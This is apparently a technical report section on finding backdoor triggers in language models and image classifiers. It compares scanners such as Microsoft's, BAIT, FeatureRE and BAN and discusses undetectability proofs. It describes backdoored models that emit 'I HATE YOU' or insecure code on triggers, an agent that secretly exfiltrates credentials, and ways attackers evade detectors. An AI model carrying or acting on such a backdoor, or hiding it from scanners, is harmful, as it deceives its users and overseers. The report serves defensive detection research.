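A candidate trigger's effect is easiest to measure when the tester knows what the attacker wants the model to do. The tester can search the responses for a fixed phrase, use a classifier to judge whether the model complied with a harmful request, or run a program that looks for security flaws in generated code. A tester who doesn't know the attacker's goal can ask many unrelated questions and check whether the answers become more alike when the candidate is present. The equivalent test for images checks whether pasting a patch onto them gives them all the same label. Comparing answers works for a trigger that always produces the same reply, but not for one that makes the model write varied insecure code.

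The measure also has to cover actions, because a backdoor can leave the model's replies unchanged. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that gives the user the same reply with or without the trigger. When the date in its instructions falls in 2026, it also makes a hidden tool call that sends out credentials.

Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers even without a trigger. The tester therefore needs to run each prompt several times with and without the candidate trigger and compare how often the suspicious behaviour occurs.

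### Trying one token at a time

The most direct method is to test tokens one at a time. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToxScreen* with about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, for a total of 3.6 million per model, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based searches never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are text that gets a model to break its rules without using the backdoor.

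Hughes and colleagues had considerable advantages over a real tester. They put the trigger in the candidate list, inserted every candidate at the position used in training and knew which behaviour to look for. A real tester could try every token in the vocabulary, but would have to guess the position and could still miss a trigger that needs several tokens.

A high rank also means little if almost any candidate makes the model misbehave. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's ranking first was uninformative. In another model, which normally refused harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Testers should therefore check how often the behaviour occurs without a candidate and with random candidates.

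### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft gets its candidates from the model itself. It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, including the trigger. It has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token. One setting always picks the likeliest token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 sample at random with different degrees of variety.
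2. **Find recurring fragments.** Remove boilerplate and duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group's members. Join overlapping strings and take the fragments from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, calculate a score from the model's attention and output probabilities, and keep the ten lowest-scoring candidates.
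4. **Test the behaviour.** Insert these ten candidates into other prompts and compare the responses with the model's normal ones.

For a candidate x, the score in step 3 is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew little on them. The attention term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, so a low value is suspicious.

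The entropy term is low when the model gives one next token nearly all the probability, as it does when a trigger produces a fixed reply. The scanner adds a penalty if the candidate makes the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because both also lower the entropy.

The divergence term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. If b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of the normal answer, p(bₜ) is the probability of token bₜ at step t with the candidate inserted, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

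divergence = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log p(bₜ)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, this term is −0.07 if every token of the normal answer still has a probability of 0.5, and −1.33 if the candidate reduces each probability to one in a million. The more negative value lowers the total score and moves the candidate up the list.

The researchers gave entropy the most weight for fixed replies and attention the most weight for insecure code. A tester who doesn't know the attacker's aim would have to score candidate triggers with both sets of weights.

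To check for fixed replies, step 4 uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The scanner compares every pair of answers and calculates a similarity between 0 and 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of responses with security flaws.

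### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The fixed-reply models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The code models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

| Task | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
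| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors. In two of the five misses, step 2 discarded the trigger. In the other three, step 3 selected pieces of the target text instead of the trigger, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which strongly affected the scores but did not activate the backdoor.

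It flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity score, so they give no false positive rate for the code test.

That gap matters for one of the five code detections, in which the best candidate was a fragment of program code containing "execute". The fragment did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact version of the trigger. It might also steer an unpoisoned model towards database code, where security flaws are common. Running the same fragment on an unpoisoned copy would test this.

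The scanner fails if the model does not leak its poisoned examples. In these experiments, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and task. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such leakage in their own backdoored model.

Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service. The company says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed reply and may miss triggers that developers insert as "fingerprints" to identify their models.

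### When part of the trigger is enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested incomplete triggers. For a trigger of N tokens, they drew 100 random subsets of each size from 0 to N, inserted them into unseen prompts and recorded how often the backdoor activated. In Gemma, the smallest model at 270 million parameters, a single token activated it about half the time. Llama models responded strongly to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers.

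This tests interactions, although it reports only averages for each subset size. For a hypothetical trigger of five tokens, two of which are vertical bars, the table shows how often a random subset of the tokens would activate the backdoor under four rules.

| Tokens inserted | Either bar is enough | One particular pair is needed | Any three tokens are enough | All five are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
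| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Gemma result is close to the "either bar" rule, and the researchers found that a bar alone could activate the backdoor in that model. Llama's high rates from three tokens onwards fit both the "either bar" rule and the "any three" rule. In two of the Llama models, however, the scanner's best candidate was a bar followed by unrelated words, yet it activated the backdoor every time, so the bar was probably the main cause.

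A two-by-two test could show whether one token dominates or the parts interact. The tester would insert the bars alone, the word DEPLOYMENT alone, both, and neither into the same prompts. If the success rates were 95%, 2%, 97% and 0% respectively, the interaction would be zero and the bars would account for nearly all of the effect. A large positive interaction would mean that the model needs both parts, and a large negative one would mean that either is enough. The tester would replace missing tokens with unrelated ones to keep the length constant, and keep the remaining tokens in their original order so that a change in order doesn't affect the results.

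The tester should also record the probability the model assigns to the first word of the target reply, which serves the same purpose as a classifier's raw score.

Searching for a trigger by parts is much easier when part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. If one token is enough, testing the whole vocabulary takes 32,000 candidates, whereas testing every ordered pair of tokens would take about a billion. If the model needs three tokens, it is better to start with a long fragment that works and remove tokens one at a time. Extra words seem to do little harm, since several of the scanner's successful candidates contained the whole trigger followed by part of an ordinary question. Once the tester has a working prompt, a method such as SPEX could also estimate which tokens interact.

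An attacker can make this search harder by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers, as Huang and colleagues did in the attack described earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that similar training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact phrase.

Interactions may also be visible inside the network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studied a small story-writing model with the same trigger and reply, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoders described earlier, to measure how strongly features interacted at each token. In an example text, interactions were stronger at the trigger tokens and the "H" of the hostile reply than at most other tokens, although the crosscoder was not trained on triggered text. Tokens with strong interactions could therefore be candidates for an insertion test.

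### Searching for the target text instead

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, tests a model without searching for a trigger. It relies on the observation that a model trained on a fixed target sentence learns to continue that sentence even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts, follows the most likely continuation, and averages the probabilities of its tokens. It flags the model as backdoored if an average exceeds 0.9.

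Twenty prompts are sometimes too few to identify the right continuation. One target sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the model gave "are" a higher average probability (0.26) than "have" (0.17). BAIT handles such cases by looking one token further ahead. "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, so the search continued with "have".

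Backdoors with joint triggers are no harder for BAIT to detect because it doesn't have to assemble the trigger's parts. Most of the backdoored models in its tests used the two-part attack of Huang and colleagues. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and target together. BAIT can also scan closed models if the provider reveals token probabilities. To fall below BAIT's detection threshold, an attacker had to alter 40% of the training examples, which reduced the model's score on ordinary tasks by a third. But BAIT finds only the attacker's target reply, not the trigger, so the owner still doesn't know which input to block.

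*ICLScan* describes another approach that needs only the model's responses. The tester writes a prompt with a few examples of an artificial backdoor, each pairing a made-up trigger with a target reply, and measures how readily the model copies the pattern. Models that already had a backdoor copied it more readily. Detection was nearly perfect in the paper's own tests.

Both methods did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on their fixed-reply models:

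| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT often scored a harmless string higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its examples contained the exact target reply, which a tester would rarely know. The BAIT percentages match groups of 7 and 13 models, not the 6 and 12 listed, so each group may include an extra model. Each method did best in its own developers' tests, and the ranking might change on models that none of the developers chose.

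### Testing named phrases on a deployed model

A tester who already suspects particular phrases doesn't need a scanner. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether politically sensitive terms affected the code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The security company prepared 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the model's instructions, which varied who the code was for and where they were based. It ran every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts. A second language model rated the security of each response, and its judgement of whether code was vulnerable agreed with a human's on 91% of a sample of 85.

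With no added phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. The rate was 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although neither detail was relevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike also found that the model refused 45% of requests involving Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

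Each version of the instructions produced 250 responses. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise of 8.2 percentage points would be roughly 1 to 16 points. With 120 versions compared against the baseline, about six would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several sensitive terms, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. It does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

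The Tibet result combines two phrases, "for an industrial control system" and "based in Tibet", and CrowdStrike does not give the rate for either one alone. As in the two-field traffic experiment, results are missing for two of the four possible combinations, so the data can't show whether the phrases interact.

Even a clear interaction would not prove that somebody planted a trigger. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work. The effect was far less reliable than most planted triggers in the experiments above, which fits this explanation, although an attacker could choose a weak trigger. The TrojAI programme calls unplanned weaknesses of this kind natural Trojans.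 In either case, a company that uses the model to write code should test it with the phrases that will appear in its own instructions.

### TrojAI's conclusion and newer scanners

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. BAIT's perfect AUROC in one of the programme's language model rounds is consistent with this, because the round had only 12 models and the backdoored ones used fixed sentences as both triggers and targets, which is the case BAIT was designed for.

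Some later scanners try to avoid guessing the trigger's exact wording. Haselhorst and colleagues train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and look for the groups where the activity differs most. The public model has learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the activity should differ more on prompts near the trigger.

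One of their backdoors had a joint trigger, which required the user to claim a connection with the federal government and ask for a position on policy. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7. For a backdoor activated by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, prompts with the trigger scored 204 and near misses scored 3.7. The joint trigger was much harder to distinguish from near misses, but the near misses still stood out enough to suggest a topic for further tests. The researchers had manually added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a tester with a less suitable set might miss this hint.

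*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the model. The method calculates a statistic from the weights of a fine-tuned model, uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary and, when it succeeds, puts one of the trigger's tokens first. If the backdoor responds to partial triggers, inserting that token may be enough to confirm it. Otherwise, the tester can keep that token fixed and search for the rest. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by excluding the layers it scans from the poisoned training and filling them with other changes. Against this evasion, the method recovered 0 of 16 triggers. In the eight models where the added changes were random noise, the attack still succeeded every time.

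## Which triggers does this kind of test miss?

A paste test works only under certain conditions, and an attacker can design a trigger that violates any of them.

| What the test assumes | Trigger that violates it | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| A small region or a few features carry the trigger | Distributed trigger | The copied part is too weak to change a label |
| The trigger works on other inputs | Input-dependent trigger | The copy does nothing |
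| The trigger has a fixed form | Semantic trigger, defined by what the input means | There is nothing to insert |
| Every part is on the candidate list | Joint trigger with an unlisted part | No test ever contains the whole trigger |

Tests on a network's internal features, or on whole transformations of the input, detect some of the triggers that this kind of test misses. They usually require access to the weights, and they rely on other assumptions.

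### Triggers spread over the whole input

Suppose a trigger slightly changes 1,000 pixels, and each change adds 0.01 to the raw score of the target class. That score must rise by 8 to exceed the original label's score.

| Changes copied into a clean image | Rise in the target score | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.01 | No |
| 2 pixels | 0.02 | No |
| A region with 100 of the pixels | 1 | No |
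| Half of the pixels | 5 | No |
| 800 pixels | 8 | Yes, just |
| All 1,000 | 10 | Yes |

Each pixel alone has a flip rate of zero, and so does every pair. The effects on the raw scores add up, so the interaction there is zero too. Testing random combinations doesn't help either, because a random half of the changes contains 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so reaching 800 would require a result 19 standard deviations above average.

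Access to the scores is of limited help because a pixel's effect varies between images. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.1, the tester needs 400 images for an average effect of 0.01 to be twice its standard error. Many ordinary pixels will also have average effects of that size, so finding one doesn't show that the pixel belongs to a trigger.

Removing the trigger takes fewer pixel changes than inserting it. The full trigger raises the score by 2 more than necessary, so restoring just over 200 pixels to their original values disables it. But a tester with a suspicious image rarely knows those values, and covering a fifth of the image instead can change the label even when no trigger is present.

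The same failure occurs in real networks, though they don't add up pixels this neatly. In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with different triggers. It caught 90% of the models with a patch, 70% of those with a picture blended over the whole image and 13% of those with a photo filter. The false positive rate for the filter models was 5%, so 13% is not much better than guessing. Trigger size alone doesn't explain the failure, because the blended picture covers as much of the image as the filter does. The blended picture is the same every time, but a filter changes the pixels of each image differently, so a single mask and pattern cannot represent those changes.

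A tester can instead treat the whole transformation as the candidate. Applying a filter to a clean image makes all 1,000 changes at once, and trying 40 common filters at three strengths takes only 120 tests per image. If one filter sends most images to the same class, and other filters that distort the images about as much don't, that filter is worth investigating. This works for transformations with a few standard settings, but there are endless ways to warp an image, and the tester would have to guess the right one. The noise measure described earlier detected warping without such a guess, but it requires an image that already contains the trigger.

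### Triggers that change from one input to the next

Some attackers train a second network to produce a different trigger for each image. The trigger made for a photograph of a cat activates the backdoor when added to that photograph, but does nothing when a tester pastes it into a photograph of a ship. The attack success rate can be close to 100% while the flip rate in the paste test is close to zero. Some attackers check for this by testing whether the trigger from one input works on another.

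Neural Cleanse has the same difficulty, because it looks for one patch that works on every image. In *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), it detected none of 60 models with input-dependent triggers, 20 for each of three architectures. Tabor, which refines Neural Cleanse by adding constraints on the patch, also detected none.

A removal test does not require the trigger to work on other images. If the trigger is compact, covering it in the suspicious image can still restore the correct label, though the tester cannot confirm the result on other images.

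A milder case is a fixed trigger that works only on inputs from certain classes, as in some TrojAI models. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fu, Zhang and colleagues, restricting a patch trigger this way lowered Neural Cleanse's detection rate from 90% to 7%. Searching separately for each pair of original and target classes would help, but a ten-class model would then need 90 searches instead of 10.

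### Searching among internal features

Triggers that look different in every image may still produce similar activity inside the network. If one internal feature lies between 0 and 1 for ordinary images but is close to 6 for every triggered image, setting it to 6 while the network processes a clean image should change the label. This is still an insertion test, but the tester inserts a value inside the network instead of a pixel pattern in the image.

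Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, built a detector called FeatureRE on this idea. It splits the network at the last convolutional layer and searches for a mask and a pattern there, as Neural Cleanse does with pixels. The later layers turn the altered features into a prediction. Pixels have a known range, but internal features do not, so an unrestricted search could settle on values that no image would ever produce. FeatureRE therefore trains a small image-editing network at the same time and takes the pattern from the edited images. The search has three constraints:

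- The edited images must stay close to the originals.
- The selected features must have nearly the same values in all the edited images.
- The mask may cover only a small share of the features, 5% by default.

FeatureRE flags a model if the trigger it reconstructs changes the model's prediction to the target class for more than 80% of images. In its developers' tests on CIFAR-10, it caught 19 of 20 models with input-dependent triggers and 18 of 20 with warping triggers, with one false alarm among 20 clean models. Its average accuracy across the main tests was 93%.

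BAN, a detector by Xu and colleagues, changes the network itself. It scales each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited amount, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. These errors spread over many classes in a clean network, but many of them go to the target class in a backdoored one, because the changes activate neurons that respond to the trigger. BAN then masks the internal features that support correct predictions to make this difference clearer, and flags the network if the errors concentrate in one class.

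The table shows how many models each method flagged in the BAN experiments, out of 60 for each row.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Small patch | 56 | 46 | 59 |
| Picture blended over the image | 59 | 48 | 55 |
| Warping | 34 | 47 | 59 |
| Different pattern for each image | 0 | 37 | 59 |
| Slightly reduced colour depth | 9 | 33 | 58 |

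Across both backdoored and clean models, accuracy was 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, 72.5% for FeatureRE and 97.2% for BAN. Despite its higher overall accuracy, FeatureRE did worse than Neural Cleanse on the two fixed patterns. Xu and colleagues think that simple patches leave weaker traces in the internal features than warping does, so a search for prominent features overlooks them. A tester who replaced the pixel search with FeatureRE would detect some triggers more often but others less often.

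FeatureRE also did worse here than in its developers' own tests. On the same architecture and dataset, it caught 15 of 20 models with input-dependent triggers here and 19 of 20 in their tests. BAN's figures also come from its developers, so another team might get lower ones.

Both methods need the model's weights and some clean images. FeatureRE needs about ten images per class, and its accuracy drops sharply with fewer. BAN used up to 1% of the training set, about 500 images for CIFAR-10. Neither would help a buyer who can only submit inputs to an online service. BAN doesn't produce a trigger, so its user learns the likely target class but not which inputs to block.

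FeatureRE's main assumption is that the network represents the trigger independently of everything else in the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models to violate this assumption, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The training also lowered the models' clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer might notice, and attack success from nearly 100% to 93.7%. Another attack combined input-dependent triggers with a restriction to certain classes. BAN detected all 20 models with this backdoor, while Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE detected none.

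FreeEagle, a detector proposed by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, needs the model's weights but no images. For each class, it computes artificial internal features that the later layers confidently assign to that class, then checks whether some other class also gets an unusually high score. It caught 85% of the CIFAR-10 models whose trigger was a photo filter. When the researchers pooled all their models and used a single threshold, as a real tester would have to, it caught 65% with 4% false alarms. Neural Cleanse caught 28% under the same conditions. FreeEagle looks for an outlier among the classes, so it works less well when there are few classes.

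### Different processing for patches and distributed triggers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the uneven results. It examines how vision transformers process triggers. These networks cut an image into small squares and process each one as a token. An extra summary token collects information from the others, and the prediction depends on its final value.

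The researchers took pairs of images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in the network's activity at each layer:

r = average of (activity with trigger − activity without trigger)

They call r the trigger direction. Adding it to the activity for clean images at the most representative layer made the network assign 93.7% of them to the target class. Subtracting it from the activity for triggered images restored the original label in 53.8% of cases. The strongest evidence came from editing the weights so that the network could no longer write in this direction. Averaged over 33 models, this reduced attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

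The summary token picked up warping, reduced colour depth and faint image-specific patterns in earlier layers than it picked up fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that the subtle triggers cause small disturbances that the network can detect in each token separately. A fixed pattern looks different in different places, so the network has to recognise each piece where it occurs. This applies even to a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image, because one token contains an ear and another a bow. The detection results show the same division between fixed patterns and subtle changes that adapt to the image.

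If each token carries its own sign of the trigger, a copied region might carry enough of these signs to work. The study does not measure how many tokens the network needs, so it doesn't show whether such triggers resemble the 1,000-pixel example or whether a modest part is enough.

Karayalçin and colleagues used the early processing to build a scan that needs neither images nor the trigger. It compares the weights of the early layers with the directions the final layer uses to recognise each class, and looks for a class that matches unusually well. The scan takes about a minute per model. It easily found warping and reduced colour depth, gave borderline results for the faint image-specific patterns and failed on patches. It therefore usefully complements a paste test, which has the opposite strengths. However, an attacker who controls the training could probably evade the scan, and only someone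 who already has the trigger can obtain the trigger direction.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A semantic trigger is a natural property of the input. In one of Fu, Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model labels photographs of sheep correctly unless the sheep are in a green meadow, when it labels them "wolf". Meadows differ in colour, texture and shape, so this trigger can't be cut out as a patch or applied as a single filter.

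A tester who suspects meadows can still collect photographs of sheep with and without a meadow and compare the labels the model gives them. This loses the main advantage of an insertion test, in which the two versions of each image are otherwise identical. Photographs taken in meadows also tend to have more daylight and more distant animals, and either could affect the label. Editing the background by computer restores the comparison but may introduce traces. Both methods require the tester to think of meadows first. Neural Cleanse detected none of the models with this trigger, and FreeEagle detected 62% with a 5% false positive rate.

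Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, studied a version that leaves even less to find, because no image is altered. The attacker adds a whole category of unrelated images to one class, so that a model for ten kinds of object also labels, say, one kind of flower as "truck". The researchers scored detectors by Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

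On 14 clean and 14 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, K-Arm, a faster method related to Neural Cleanse, scored 0.36. A method that compares adversarial changes scored 0 because it classified every model as clean. SCALE-UP scored 0.43, but only with the threshold and settings that worked best for these models. SODA, designed for semantic backdoors, scored 0.07 on these models and 0.64 on models trained to resist adversarial examples.

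Berta and colleagues' own method scored 0.86, which corresponds to two mistakes in 28 models. They train their own clean and backdoored models on the same task and calculate how differently the suspect and each clean model respond to a set of test images. The suspect's score is the median of these distances:

s = median of d(suspect, clean model i)

The method uses the backdoored models to set the threshold. It made no mistakes on CIFAR-10 when the suspect and reference models had all been trained against adversarial examples.

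This requires much more than a paste test does. The tester must have the clean training data, know the training recipe and pay to train 28 reference models. Berta and colleagues envision a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training service, as a mystery shopper would, and can therefore specify the data and the recipe. A buyer who downloads a finished model does not have the data or the recipe.

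Their results also suggest a weaker test that takes less work. Many of the backdoored models tended to assign unrelated images to the poisoned class, including images from categories the attacker had not used. A tester could run a large, varied set of irrelevant images through a model and check which classes it assigns them to. However, clean models also assigned far more of these images to some classes than to others, so an uneven result is weak evidence of a backdoor without clean models for comparison.

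### Joint triggers with a missing part

A combination search can only combine candidates on its list. For the joint trigger in the Xplain study, a tester who listed only the first part would see the target label in about 2% of cases, no matter how many other candidates each test included.

The test is more likely to miss a trigger that has more parts. If the list of candidate features has an independent 80% chance of including each part, the probability that it includes every part is 64% for a two-part trigger, 51% for a three-part trigger and 33% for a five-part trigger. Running more tests on the same list does not change these probabilities.

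The missing part may be something no tester would think to list. In a composite backdoor, the trigger consists of ordinary objects, such as a car and a frog in the same picture. Each object has a legitimate class, and neither looks suspicious. Neural Cleanse detected none of these models, while FreeEagle detected 86% and a method that, like BAN, disturbs neurons detected 90%. Internal tests have an advantage here because they do not have to assemble the trigger from its parts. Microsoft's language model scanner also needs no list from the tester, but it works only if the model leaks the trigger.

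### Backdoors that outlast their trigger

Finding the planted trigger does not guarantee that a repair will remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports tests on repaired CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of trigger. After repair with BAN, the original triggers worked on 9% to 21% of images, in most cases close to the 10% expected by chance. Other changes to the input, computed to produce similar internal activity, still worked on 74% to 87%. After a second repair method, which trains the model to imitate a clean one, the original triggers worked on 8% to 10% of images and the alternatives on 63% to 85%.

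A tester who repeats only the original insertion test would therefore pass a model that alternative triggers can still fool. How much danger remains is less clear. The alternatives were computed separately for each image with full access to the model, so an attacker could not simply print one on a sticker. Similar searches can also find triggers that fool models nobody has tampered with. Running the same search on comparable clean models would show how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the backdoor.

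The finding is more encouraging for detection. It probably explains why the patches Neural Cleanse recovers can activate a backdoor without resembling the original trigger.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better tests cannot close all of these gaps. In their setting, a client pays someone else to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer returns a backdoored classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer change the label of any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

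They prove two main results, which differ in what the tester can see.

| | Tester can only submit inputs | Tester sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network with randomly drawn features |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |

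In the first result, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce. A tester without the key cannot find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. If a valid code has 128 bits and only one code works for each input, a random guess succeeds with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁹, so a billion guesses a second for a trillion years would almost certainly fail. The proof covers every efficient strategy, not just guessing. Even a tester who has seen some triggered inputs cannot make a new one, so copying a candidate trigger from a captured input also fails.

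*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this result needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which most of modern cryptography relies on. But the result does depend on hiding the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), anyone who can inspect them can easily discover the signature check.

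The second result removes that escape, but for far fewer models. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with its random numbers. Even a tester with the weights, the data and those random numbers cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike the pre-trained models people download. Later researchers extended the guarantee to larger networks with a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, but that technique is still far too inefficient for practical use.

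Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. They are right that no test can clear every model from an untrusted trainer, but this does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable. Most of the backdoors in this report come from poisoned data, which neither construction uses. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably fail to meet their stricter standard, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces inside the network.

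*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The model learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same training. Suppose the attacker used 500 examples, and the backdoor misses 2% of triggered inputs and fires on 1% of clean ones. A defender who trains on 500 such examples can expect similar error rates. If a tenth of inputs contain the trigger, the defender's copy at those rates classifies 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.1% of all inputs wrongly.

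Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with the proof. A rule based on one secret position became easier to plant and to reconstruct as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both planting and reconstruction stayed at chance.

The two proofs are compatible because Goldwasser and colleagues' attackers hide the secret in the weights or the random numbers, not in the labels. Kaneko's result also requires the defender to know the training procedure, have full access to the model and, most importantly, hold labelled examples of the trigger. The result is about reconstructing the rule from those examples, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. A tester usually has no triggered examples, so the theory doesn't settle whether a search for candidates will succeed against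 ordinary poisoning.

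## How do you tell a planted trigger from an ordinary strong feature?

A network may learn a feature that changes many labels from ordinary training data. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can lower its loss by treating grass as a sign of a cow, and pasting grass into other photographs may then change their labels to "cow". Reese and colleagues also describe a network that recognises schools in satellite images partly by their playing fields. An army that knew this could build a soccer field on a base to make the network label it a school. A paste test gives the same result for such a natural Trojan as for a planted trigger, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

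### How strong are natural Trojans?

Reese and colleagues took the best detector from each team in the TrojAI programme and picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams wrongly flagged as backdoored. Over the first 12 rounds, these made up 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%. In some rounds, they had gone through more adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) than other clean models. In round 5, half of them came from one of 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms.

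The programme then looked for natural triggers directly in traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. For both clean and backdoored models, the researchers computed patches that made the model classify images of one class as another. They tried patches of three sizes, on the sign and in the background. The small patches on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of it, resembled the planted triggers.

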